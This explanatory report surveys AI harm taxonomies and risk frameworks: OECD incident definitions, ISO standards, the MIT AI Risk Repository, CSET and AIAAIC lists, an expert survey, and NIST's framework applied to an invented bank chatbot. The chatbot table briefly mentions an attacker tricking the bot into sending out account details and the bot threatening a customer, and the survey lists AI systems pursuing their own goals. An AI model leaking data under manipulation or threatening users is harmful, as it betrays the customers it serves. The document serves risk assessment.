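# Harm taxonomies and risk assessment frameworks for deployed AI systems

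## What risk assessment and incident reporting involve

Risk assessment means judging, usually before an AI system goes into use, what harm it might do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Incident reporting begins after something has happened, when someone has to decide whether to tell an authority. Governments want both because checks before release miss some harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives two reasons for this. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can show unexpected abilities after release. A general-purpose model is also used in so many fields that the possible harms, and the people who might suffer them, vary widely.

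Risk assessment and incident reporting both need a harm taxonomy, an ordered list of the kinds of damage an AI system can do. Without one, two assessors will look for different harms in the same system, and two regulators will count different events as incidents.

### The basic terms

Harm is damage to people, organisations, property, society or the environment. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, sorts harm into physical, psychological, reputational, economic and environmental harm, plus harm to the public interest and to human rights. Some harms, such as lost money, are easy to count, but psychological harm is harder to measure than a physical injury such as a broken leg.

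A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. A hiring tool that gives low marks to anyone with a career gap is a hazard from the day it is deployed, and harm occurs when someone is denied a job because of it.

Severity is how bad a harm is, usually rated on a scale such as minor, major and critical. Risk combines severity with likelihood. The OECD gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a crowded district, because the consequences would be worse. Risk managers outside the safety field often use "risk" more loosely, for any departure from what an organisation expects, good or bad. This causes confusion when people used to one sense try to apply a standard that uses the other.

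Laws on AI often distinguish between providers and deployers. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software company sells a CV-screening tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The distinction matters because the provider knows how the tool works, the deployer sees how it affects applicants, and either may have a duty to report.

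An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event in which it could have contributed to harm but did not. For example, a hiring tool rejects a qualified applicant, but a recruiter reverses the decision before the rejection letter goes out. Organizations differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events, while the OECD classifies them as hazards rather than incidents.

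### The OECD's definitions of 2024

According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the organisation's experts and member governments spent more than 18 months developing a common vocabulary so that regulators in different countries could compare cases. They defined an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four classes of harm. The definition of a serious incident has the same structure but requires more severe harm.

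| Class of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to the health of one or more people | A death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | A serious violation or serious breach |
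| Property, communities and the environment | Harm to any of them | Serious harm to any of them |

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident in one of these classes, and a serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or worse. The most severe category is the AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

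The classes cover more than their names suggest. Perset and Aranda put harm to mental health under health, hate speech and disinformation under rights, and financial loss under property. Damage to elections counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that treat elections as such, and as harm to communities elsewhere, so the same event can fall into different classes in different countries.

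The classification depends heavily on the word "serious", which Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define. In the infrastructure class, a disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. If a failure blacks out a city for three days and engineers then restore the power, the disruption is plainly serious but arguably reversible. The incident would then have to qualify through another class, perhaps because people died. The EU AI Act's legal definition of a serious incident also requires infrastructure disruption to be irreversible.

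Perset and Aranda chose the phrase "series of events" so that an accumulation of small incidents could add up to a serious one, but they don't say how many small incidents that takes. The OECD's template for reports doesn't settle the matter either. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items that a report can contain. Seven are mandatory, including the type of harm and its severity, but the number of people affected is optional.

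### The assessment cycle

The general procedure for assessing risk is a six-step cycle set out in *Risk management* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that practitioners call ISO 31000. The standard applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. It is guidance only, so companies cannot be certified against it. ISO reviewed and confirmed the text in 2023 and opened a ballot on a draft of the next edition in January 2026.

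1. Set the context. The organisation decides what the assessment covers and studies the setting in which the system will work. It also fixes its risk criteria: how much risk it will accept, how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will turn the two into a level of risk.
2. Identify the risks, including those whose sources lie outside the organisation's control.
3. Analyse each risk. How likely is it, what would follow, how well do the existing safeguards work, and how confident is anyone in these answers? ISO concedes that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which hurts most when the consequences are severe.
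4. Evaluate, by comparing the results with the criteria from the start of the process. The organisation may decide to act, to study the risk further or to do nothing more.
5. Treat the risks that need it. The organisation can abandon the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the harm less likely or less damaging, share the cost through insurance, or knowingly keep the risk.
6. Monitor what happens, since a treatment can fail or create new risks, and go round again.

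Strictly, ISO reserves "risk assessment" for identifying, analysing and evaluating. Most people use it for the whole cycle.

Three standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), all in the series *Information technology*, apply this cycle to AI. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice for AI, such as monitoring systems more closely if they keep learning after release, because their behaviour shifts. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) turns the cycle into requirements for a company's managers, who must approve the plan for treating risks and formally accept whatever risk remains. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing a system's impact on individuals, groups and society, and includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits in an annex. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has a voluntary framework that covers many of the same topics.

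The AI standards also cover harms that the general standard can miss. ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, and a supermarket whose system wrongly rejects an applicant may still meet its objectives by filling the post with someone else. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself.

### A worked example: scoring a CV-screening tool

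Many organisations carry out the analysis step on a grid, with five levels of likelihood along one side and five levels of severity along the other. They multiply the two scores to get a number from 1 to 25. This method does not come from ISO 31000, which leaves the choice of method to the organisation.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a CV-screening tool on 40,000 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them, or 400 people. Both the case and the scales are invented.

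| Score | Likelihood within a year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | A nuisance that someone puts right within days |
| 2 | 0.1% to 2% | One person loses a chance at a job |
| 3 | 2% to 20% | Dozens of people lose such a chance |
| 4 | 20% to 90% | Hundreds of people lose such a chance |
| 5 | Above 90% | Thousands of people lose such a chance, or someone dies |

The chain has decided in advance to accept any score up to 5, to review its safeguards if the score is between 6 and 14, and to stop using the tool at 15 or above until it has reduced the risk.

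For a single applicant, the chance of a wrongful rejection is 1%, which scores 2 for likelihood. One person loses a chance at a job, which scores 2 for severity. The product is 4, and the chain accepts the risk.

If the tool's mistakes are independent, the probability that it makes none over the whole year is 0.99⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵. Wrongful rejections are therefore virtually certain, so likelihood scores 5. Severity scores 4 because hundreds of people lose a chance at a job. The product is 20, so the chain has to stop using the tool.

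The tool was the same in both calculations. An assessor could also mix the units, asking how likely the tool is to wrong somebody (5) and how bad that is for the person concerned (2), and get 10. All three answers follow the scale correctly. The problem is partly that scores on a grid are ranks, and multiplying ranks doesn't measure the amount of harm. If *h* is the harm of one wrongful rejection, the expected harm is 0.01*h* for each applicant and 400*h* for the year, which is 40,000 times as much, but the score rose only fivefold.

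An average over all 40,000 applicants can hide a higher risk to one group. Suppose 2,000 of the applicants have taken a career break, and they receive half of the 400 wrongful rejections. Their chance of a wrongful rejection is then 10%, which raises likelihood to 3 and the score for one such applicant to 6, enough for a review.

The yearly total, alongside scores for vulnerable groups, seems the better basis for deciding whether to keep using a tool that makes thousands of decisions. The per-applicant score is useful to an applicant, but it stays at 4 whether the chain screens forty people or forty million. An assessor can't defend choosing the unit after seeing the scores. ISO 31000 puts the choice of measures at the start of the process, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires a method that gives comparable results when repeated.

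### What sets off a report

An assessment normally stays inside the company. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company should give outsiders a way to report adverse impacts and plan how to tell users about incidents, but only law can require it to inform a regulator. The condition that creates the duty to inform a regulator is called a reporting trigger, and it has five parts: an event, a threshold the event must reach, a person or company that must report, an authority that receives the report, and a deadline.

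*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, which illustrates all five. One event it covers is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The threshold is that the access results in death or bodily injury. The developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Deadlines can vary with the harm. Under the EU AI Act, providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

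With a low reporting threshold, the authority hears about nearly every incident but may be overwhelmed by trivial reports, each of which takes someone time to write. Raising the threshold reduces the number of reports but leaves some incidents unreported. In the hypothetical hiring case, a duty to report every wrongful rejection would produce 400 reports a year from a single employer. A duty to report any single event that harms 50 people would produce none, because the tool made 400 separate decisions that each harmed one person.

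Near misses make it harder to choose what should trigger an incident report. They can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. But including them would also add many reports of events that harmed no one.

A reporting trigger also does not work if the company that must report never learns of the event. In a study of cloud services running generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Harm spread thinly across many people is even harder to detect. For example, a job applicant rejected because of a hiring tool's mistake has no way of knowing about the mistake, and the employer, who never interviewed the applicant, doesn't know either.

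Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm that one model causes to many people, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The hardest case is a continuing harm spread over many people, with no single event to mark its start. A 15-day reporting deadline is of little use there because it has no start date. To learn about such harm, a regulator would probably have to request figures at regular intervals, such as a yearly error rate, instead of waiting for an event.

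## The MIT AI Risk Repository and other lists of harms

A regulator that wants regular figures on a harm has to name the harm first, and dozens of lists of harms have been published. Two lists may use the word "privacy" for different things, or put the same harms under different headings. In 2024 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to organize the lists by collecting them and classifying their contents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

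### How MIT built the repository

The group searched academic databases for documents that sort AI risks into categories, asked those documents' authors what else to include, and followed citations in both directions. It found 43 documents and copied 777 risks from them into a public database, with quotations and page numbers. By March 2025 the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more documents that December, and the total is now 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

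The MIT AI Risk Repository's 1,612 entries are not all distinct risks. Unfair discrimination, for example, appears in 63% of the source documents and makes up 6% of the entries, so nearly a hundred entries describe much the same risk.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by picking an existing classification that seemed suitable, trying to place every risk in it, and changing the categories whenever a risk did not fit. They repeated this until the categories no longer needed changing. They ended up with two taxonomies because their sources classified two kinds of thing, which no single set of categories could cover. "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" describes how a risk comes about, while "noisy training data" is a particular problem.

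The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes it), intent (whether it is the expected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether it arises before or after deployment). Each category also has an "other" option for unclear cases. In the 2025 version, 41% of risks were attributed to AI systems and 39% to humans. Intentional risks made up 34% and unintentional risks 35%, while 62% of risks arose after deployment and 13% before. The coders recorded what each source document said without interpreting it, so these figures describe how people write about AI risk, not how often harms occur.

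The domain taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Two of its subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data; attacks on AI systems | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 4% | 46% |
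| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks and weapons; fraud | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance; loss of human agency | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI goals that conflict with human ones; unreliable performance | 26% | 75% |

The average document mentioned only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covered 19. The repository is useful in practice because a company that adopts a single published list as its checklist will probably miss most of the subjects covered by other lists.

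Several of the 24 are conditions that make harm more likely, rather than harms themselves. "Governance failure", "competitive dynamics" (developers or states racing one another) and "lack of transparency" are closer to hazards. That is fine in a list of risks, but it causes problems when someone uses the list to sort events that have already happened.

### Two taxonomies made for incidents

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a framework for analysing such events in 2023. It defines AI harm as harm or potential harm that an entity experiences and that is "directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. The OECD's definition of an incident is wider because it also includes harm that a system indirectly leads to.

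CSET separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that occurred from harm that may occur. Tangible harm is observable, verifiable and definitive, such as property damage. Intangible harm cannot be directly observed or has no material or physical effect. CSET expects data on tangible harm to be more consistent and less noisy because such harm is easier to detect. Within these divisions, CSET suggests categories such as financial loss, differential treatment and violation of privacy, but it leaves users to add their own and to write the detailed definitions. The framework is a basis for building taxonomies, and CSET used it to build one for the AI Incident Database.

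The second taxonomy comes from AIAAIC, an independent project that has collected more than 1,500 incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides harm into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These types contain 69 specific harms. Annotators can attach as many harms as apply to an incident, and they mark each one as actual if public sources state that it happened, or potential if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely.

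The AIAAIC list separates two harms that other lists tend to blur, addiction and over-reliance. It classes addiction as a psychological harm and defines it as emotional or material dependence on a technology. It defines over-reliance as an unfettered or obsessive belief in a system's accuracy or other qualities. The distinction is useful because someone can depend on a chatbot for company without believing what it says, and a doctor can trust a diagnostic tool too much without being attached to it. MIT puts both harms in one subdomain. AIAAIC also links them, listing addiction as a possible result of over-reliance.

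In the AIAAIC list, societal destabilisation means strikes, demonstrations and other unrest caused by problems such as job losses, unfair algorithmic decisions or disinformation. Economic instability means uncontrolled fluctuations in the financial system. None of MIT's 24 subdomains names a financial crisis. A market crash caused by trading programs reacting to one another would probably go under "multi-agent risks", which include cascading failures and are grouped with technical problems rather than economic ones.

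Even a list of 69 entries splits some harms awkwardly. If AI puts a town's largest employer out of business, the redundancies count as job losses (societal), the families' hardship as livelihood loss (financial), and any protest as destabilisation (also societal). An annotator can tick all three, but someone searching under "political and economic" would not find the case.

### One wrongful arrest under three taxonomies

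In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had wrongly matched his old driving-licence photograph to a still of the thief from the shop's security video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

| Taxonomy | Entry for the arrest | What the entry leaves out |
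|---|---|---|
| MIT | Unintentional, after deployment; cause either AI or human; one domain, probably system failures | The loss of liberty |
| CSET | Harm that occurred; violation of civil rights, possibly differential treatment | Why it happened, and how severe it was |
| AIAAIC | Actual loss of liberty; probably also loss of due process, trauma and damage to reputation | Why it happened, and who was responsible |

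The MIT entry takes the most judgement. The software produced the false match, but detectives decided to act on it, so "AI" and "human" are both defensible answers to the question about cause. Three subdomains could also apply. "Lack of capability or robustness" fits if the main fault was a bad match. "Unequal performance across groups" could fit because Williams is Black and, in tests, many face-recognition systems have made more false matches on Black faces. "Over-reliance and unsafe use" fits if the main failure was that officers treated a lead as proof. The repository files each risk under the single heading that fits best, and the choice here would affect the remedy. Better software might fix the first two problems, while the third calls for a rule that officers need other evidence before they make an arrest.

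Under CSET's framework, it is clear that harm occurred and who suffered it, but less clear whether the harm was tangible. Thirty hours in a cell can be observed and verified, but a violation of someone's rights need not have any physical effect. Anyone adapting the framework has to write a rule for such cases, and two users could reasonably write opposite rules.

The AIAAIC list has an entry that fits almost exactly, loss of the right to liberty and security, whose definition includes arbitrary arrest and false imprisonment. The list does not record causes. Abercrombie and colleagues left them out on purpose, to keep the list independent of particular technologies, and mention adding them as future work.

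If the detectives had checked where Williams was on the day of the theft and had never gone to his house, CSET's framework and the AIAAIC list would both count the false match as a potential harm. The MIT entry would not change, because the causal taxonomy doesn't record whether the harm took place.

### Whether different people classify alike

Abercrombie and colleagues tested their list by using it. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members of the working group made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, compared the results, and rewrote definitions where they had diverged. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

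α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance can be large. Suppose two annotators mark ten harms as actual or potential. They both choose "actual" for six and "potential" for two, and they split on the other two, so they agree 80% of the time. Because "actual" is the more common answer, they would disagree by chance on only about 44% of harms, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.44, or roughly 0.55.

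The paper reports no alpha score for the list, though it says the average should rise as the definitions improve and will probably never reach 1. The exercise is good evidence that the group found and fixed ambiguities. But the annotators had written the definitions themselves, and nobody outside the group had tried the list, so it is weak evidence that a journalist or a regulator's clerk would classify an incident as the group does.

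Consistent sorting matters more as the collections grow. MIT Sloan describes an AI Incident Tracker that connects the repository's risks to over 1,400 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), a project with CSET, applies several taxonomies to more than 1,000 governance documents. Few organisations could pay people to sort that much material twice. A language model could do it cheaply, but agreement between two runs is weak evidence that it sorted correctly, because it may misunderstand a category the same way every time. A better test is to have several people sort the same sample independently, check that they agree with each other, and then compare the model's results with theirs.

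Studies that sort real incidents have produced some useful results despite this. Abercrombie and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Dafna Burema and colleagues, who analysed 125 incidents in policing, education, politics, healthcare and the car industry. Some ethical problems appeared across sectors, while others were specific to one sector and followed from how it worked before AI arrived. This is a reason not to rely on a general list alone, since a hospital and a police force can both tick "discrimination" and still need to look for it in different places.

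### What 272 experts made of the 24 risks

None of these lists ranks its entries. The number of repository entries on a subject can't serve as a ranking, since it only measures how often authors mention that subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) therefore surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in repeated rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

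Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 (environmental harm) to 163 (lack of transparency). For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. The scale defined each level for ten areas of harm, three of which are shown here.

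| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
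| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Five risks came out on top. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
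| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Only 0.05 separates first place from fifth, so the order within the top five means very little. Mean severity also doesn't show how an expert spread the points across the levels. An expert who gives 10 points to minor harm, 40 to substantial, 40 to severe and 10 to catastrophic has a mean of 3.5. Another who gives 5, 15, 30, 25 and 25 points from the bottom level to the top has the same mean but thinks catastrophe is two and a half times as likely. Like the scores on a risk grid, the mean treats the levels as evenly spaced, although the step from 3 to 4 can mean ten thousand times as many deaths.

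The most quoted finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could do several types of harm, so a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues had first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some existing damage already exceeded that amount every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. They also concede that the levels may not match across areas of harm, and it is hard to see how they could when election interference shares a level with a loss of $10,000.

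The experts were pessimistic about economic and social risks, which they expected mitigation to reduce less. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with mitigations were concentration of power (11%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and environmental harm (12%). In their comments, the experts attributed this to structural causes that technical safeguards don't address, such as AI developers' advantage in capturing the benefits of AI. Competitive dynamics makes up only 1% of the repository's entries, but it tied for the highest severity.

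Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 risks, but 8th when every panel member chose the three risks that worried them most. Part of the gap may be due to who answered, since only members with relevant expertise rated the risk, while the whole panel chose a top three. The scale also seems a likely cause, because none of its ten areas of harm covers psychological harm or dependence. An expert who expected millions of people to become unhealthily attached to chatbots had no obvious level to assign. The welfare of AI systems scored low for a similar reason, since the scale left out harm to anything other than people, institutions, property and the natural environment. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from that score that the subject is unimportant.

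The panel disagreed most about extreme outcomes. Expected severity clustered around "substantial", but the points experts gave to catastrophe varied sharply, especially for risks with no track record, such as concentration of power or AI systems pursuing their own goals. No single risk dominated the experts' top concerns either. Weapons and cyberattacks led with just 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%.

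The experts agreed more about who was vulnerable. On a five-point scale, they rated users and affected members of the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and they assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it, although their supplement gives the second threshold as 50%. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

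The probabilities may not be reliable, because the panel consisted of people who work on AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than forecasters with a proven record. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The study is more useful as a record of which risks specialists rank near one another, and why, than as a source of odds for regulators.

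### Whether one list can be complete without overlap

The UN's advisory body on AI, as Abercrombie and colleagues note, called a comprehensive list of AI risks "for all time" a "fool's errand". A list can technically be both complete and free of overlap, contrary to a related objection, if it ends with "other" and the remaining entries exclude one another. MIT's causal taxonomy works this way, but on each of its three questions between 20% and 31% of risks fall under "other", a label that gives little information about them.

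The objection has more force against a list detailed enough to be useful, such as MIT's domains. These overlap because their headings classify risks in different ways. "Malicious actors" groups risks by who causes them, "socioeconomic and environmental harms" by what is harmed, and "system failures" by what went wrong. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which belongs under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". In their supplement, they nonetheless describe the taxonomy as designed to be free of overlap, and explain that the survey needed this because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. The example is more convincing than this description, and it suggests that adding up the 24 probabilities would be a mistake, since the same disaster may be counted in several of them.

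One reply is that nobody needs a single list, because different lists serve different purposes. The Williams case supports this. MIT's categories help to find the cause of his arrest and the AIAAIC list best describes what he lost, so using both would give a better understanding of the arrest than using either alone.

The reply works less well for statistics. The AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database define harms differently and, according to Abercrombie and colleagues, produce inconsistent results, so a rise in one can't confirm a rise in the other. A regulator who wants to know whether wrongful arrests are increasing has to pick one definition and keep to it. In a checklist used before release, overlap does little harm. An assessor loses a few minutes if over-reliance appears under two headings, but may not look for it if it doesn't appear at all.

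Using several lists also doesn't fill a gap they share. CSET's framework requires a direct link to a system's behaviour, and AIAAIC works from published reports of incidents and issues. If dependence on chatbots grew slowly across millions of users and no single case made the news, the databases might have no entry for this harm even though the taxonomies name it.

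## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and attempts to measure risk

An organisation with a good list of harms still has to decide who will look for them, how to test for them and when to stop using a system. The main US federal guide to those decisions is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wrote the voluntary framework under a 2020 act of Congress, for any organisation in any industry that builds or uses AI.

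### The framework in late 2026

Version 1.0 is still the current text. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028, but in July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST reports this instruction at the top of its online edition and says a revision is in progress.

The clearest target for deletion is the category, one of the framework's 19, that prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". It also covers who oversees an AI system and what their role is, so NIST would have to move the oversight item if it deleted the rest.

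NIST published a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

Recent US documents call AI "super intelligence" because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*, 2026). NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, updated the day after the order, still lists the framework under its old name.

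### Three groups of harm and twelve risks

NIST sorts harm by who or what suffers it. The chart *Framing AI risks* summarises the three groups:

- Harm to people includes harm to a person's rights, liberties or safety, discrimination against a group, and harm to society.
- Harm to an organisation includes disrupted operations, security breaches, lost money and a damaged reputation.
- Harm to an ecosystem includes damage to the natural environment, to supply chains and to the global financial system.

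The online guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the twelve risks that the generative AI profile adds. To see what these risks mean in practice, suppose a US bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about fees and disputed card payments. The bank buys the language model from a provider, which makes the bank the deployer. The bank and its figures are invented.

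| Risk in the profile | How it could arise with the bank's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Confabulation (confident false statements) | It quotes a fee that doesn't exist |
| Data privacy | It reveals one customer's balance to another |
| Information security | An attacker tricks it into sending out account details |
| Harmful bias | Its answers are worse in Spanish than in English |
| Human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance or emotional attachment) | A customer follows its advice on debt without checking it |
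| Information integrity | It repeats a false rumour that the bank is failing |
| Value chain and component integration | The provider updates the model and the answers change |
| Intellectual property | It reproduces a newspaper's article on mortgages |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | It threatens a customer who provokes it |
| Obscene or degrading content | A user gets it to write sexual material |
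| Environmental impacts | Running it uses electricity and water |
| Information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A user gets weapons advice from the model behind it |

Like MIT's domains, the profile's twelve risks mix harms with causes. The provider's update, for example, does harm only if the new answers are wrong. The list does not mention unemployment or a financial crisis, even though NIST counts damage to the financial system as a harm. Two of the risks, information integrity and environmental impacts, cover subjects the White House wants removed from the main framework. The White House's instruction mentions only that framework, so the profile's future is less clear.

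### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, which cover much the same activities as ISO's six-step cycle. It breaks these functions into 72 subcategories, each describing a result that an organisation should achieve.

| Function | Subcategories | What the organisation produces |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Policies, a register of its AI systems, named responsibilities, staff training, plans for retiring systems |
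| Map | 18 | A record of the system's purpose, users, limits and possible impacts, and a first decision on whether to go ahead |
| Measure | 22 | Metrics, test results, a record of risks it cannot measure, a way for users to complain and appeal |
| Manage | 13 | A ranking of risks, a response to each serious one, a record of the risk that remains, plans for monitoring, shutdown and incidents |

An organisation can pick the subcategories that suit it. NIST expects most organisations to set up the Govern function first, move on to Map, and return to each function as the system changes.

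Under the Govern function, the bank enters the chatbot in its register and makes a named executive responsible for it. It trains the staff who will supervise the chatbot and plans what to do if the provider's model fails.

Under the map function, the bank writes down the chatbot's purpose, intended users and knowledge limits. It estimates the likelihood and size of each possible impact, partly from public incident reports about similar systems. It also records its risk tolerance of one wrong answer about fees per 1,000 conversations. Finally, it decides that the chatbot may explain how to dispute a payment but may not move money.

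That last decision would also matter to the bank's regulator. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, including in customer service. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the authority it has been given and how much humans oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text for staff. The OCC does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI, so the bank could include its limit on wrong answers in its existing limits for customer service.

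Under the Measure function, the bank tests the chatbot on 5,000 past conversations, with a reviewer who did not help build it. The chatbot gives five wrong answers about fees, or 0.1%, which is exactly the limit. But NIST also asks for measures of uncertainty, and with only five errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. At three million conversations a year, that is roughly 1,000 to 7,000 wrong answers. Four of the five errors came from the 500 conversations in Spanish, an error rate of 0.8%. The bank has no good way to test whether customers will come to trust the chatbot too much, so it records that as a risk it cannot measure.

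Under the framework's "manage" function, the bank sends Spanish-language questions about fees to its staff. If the test is a fair sample, this cuts the expected number of wrong answers from 3,000 a year to 600. The bank records those 600 as the remaining risk, puts someone in charge of switching the chatbot off if it doesn't work as intended, and plans how to tell affected customers about errors.

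### Why the scores depend on judgement

The bank's decision depends on a limit it set itself. Another bank could allow only one wrong answer in 10,000 conversations and reject the same chatbot, and it would be following the framework equally well. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because acceptable risk depends on the use and the organisation. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk. The organisation itself decides whether those conditions are met.

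NIST lists reasons why AI risk is hard to measure. Laboratory results may differ from results in real use, and people can game a metric or oversimplify it. There is often no human baseline for comparison. For example, a bank's call-centre staff may misquote fees more often than its chatbot does, but without the staff's error rate, nobody can tell whether the chatbot has made customers better or worse off.

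*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that this freedom leads organisations to underestimate risk. Optimism makes teams expect too few failures, and the first estimate anyone mentions pulls later ones towards it. Teams have an incentive to give low scores, because a high score can delay a launch or require spending on safeguards. A team may also accept slightly more risk with each decision until a level it would once have refused seems normal. Few organisations have staff who understand both AI and risk management well enough to object.

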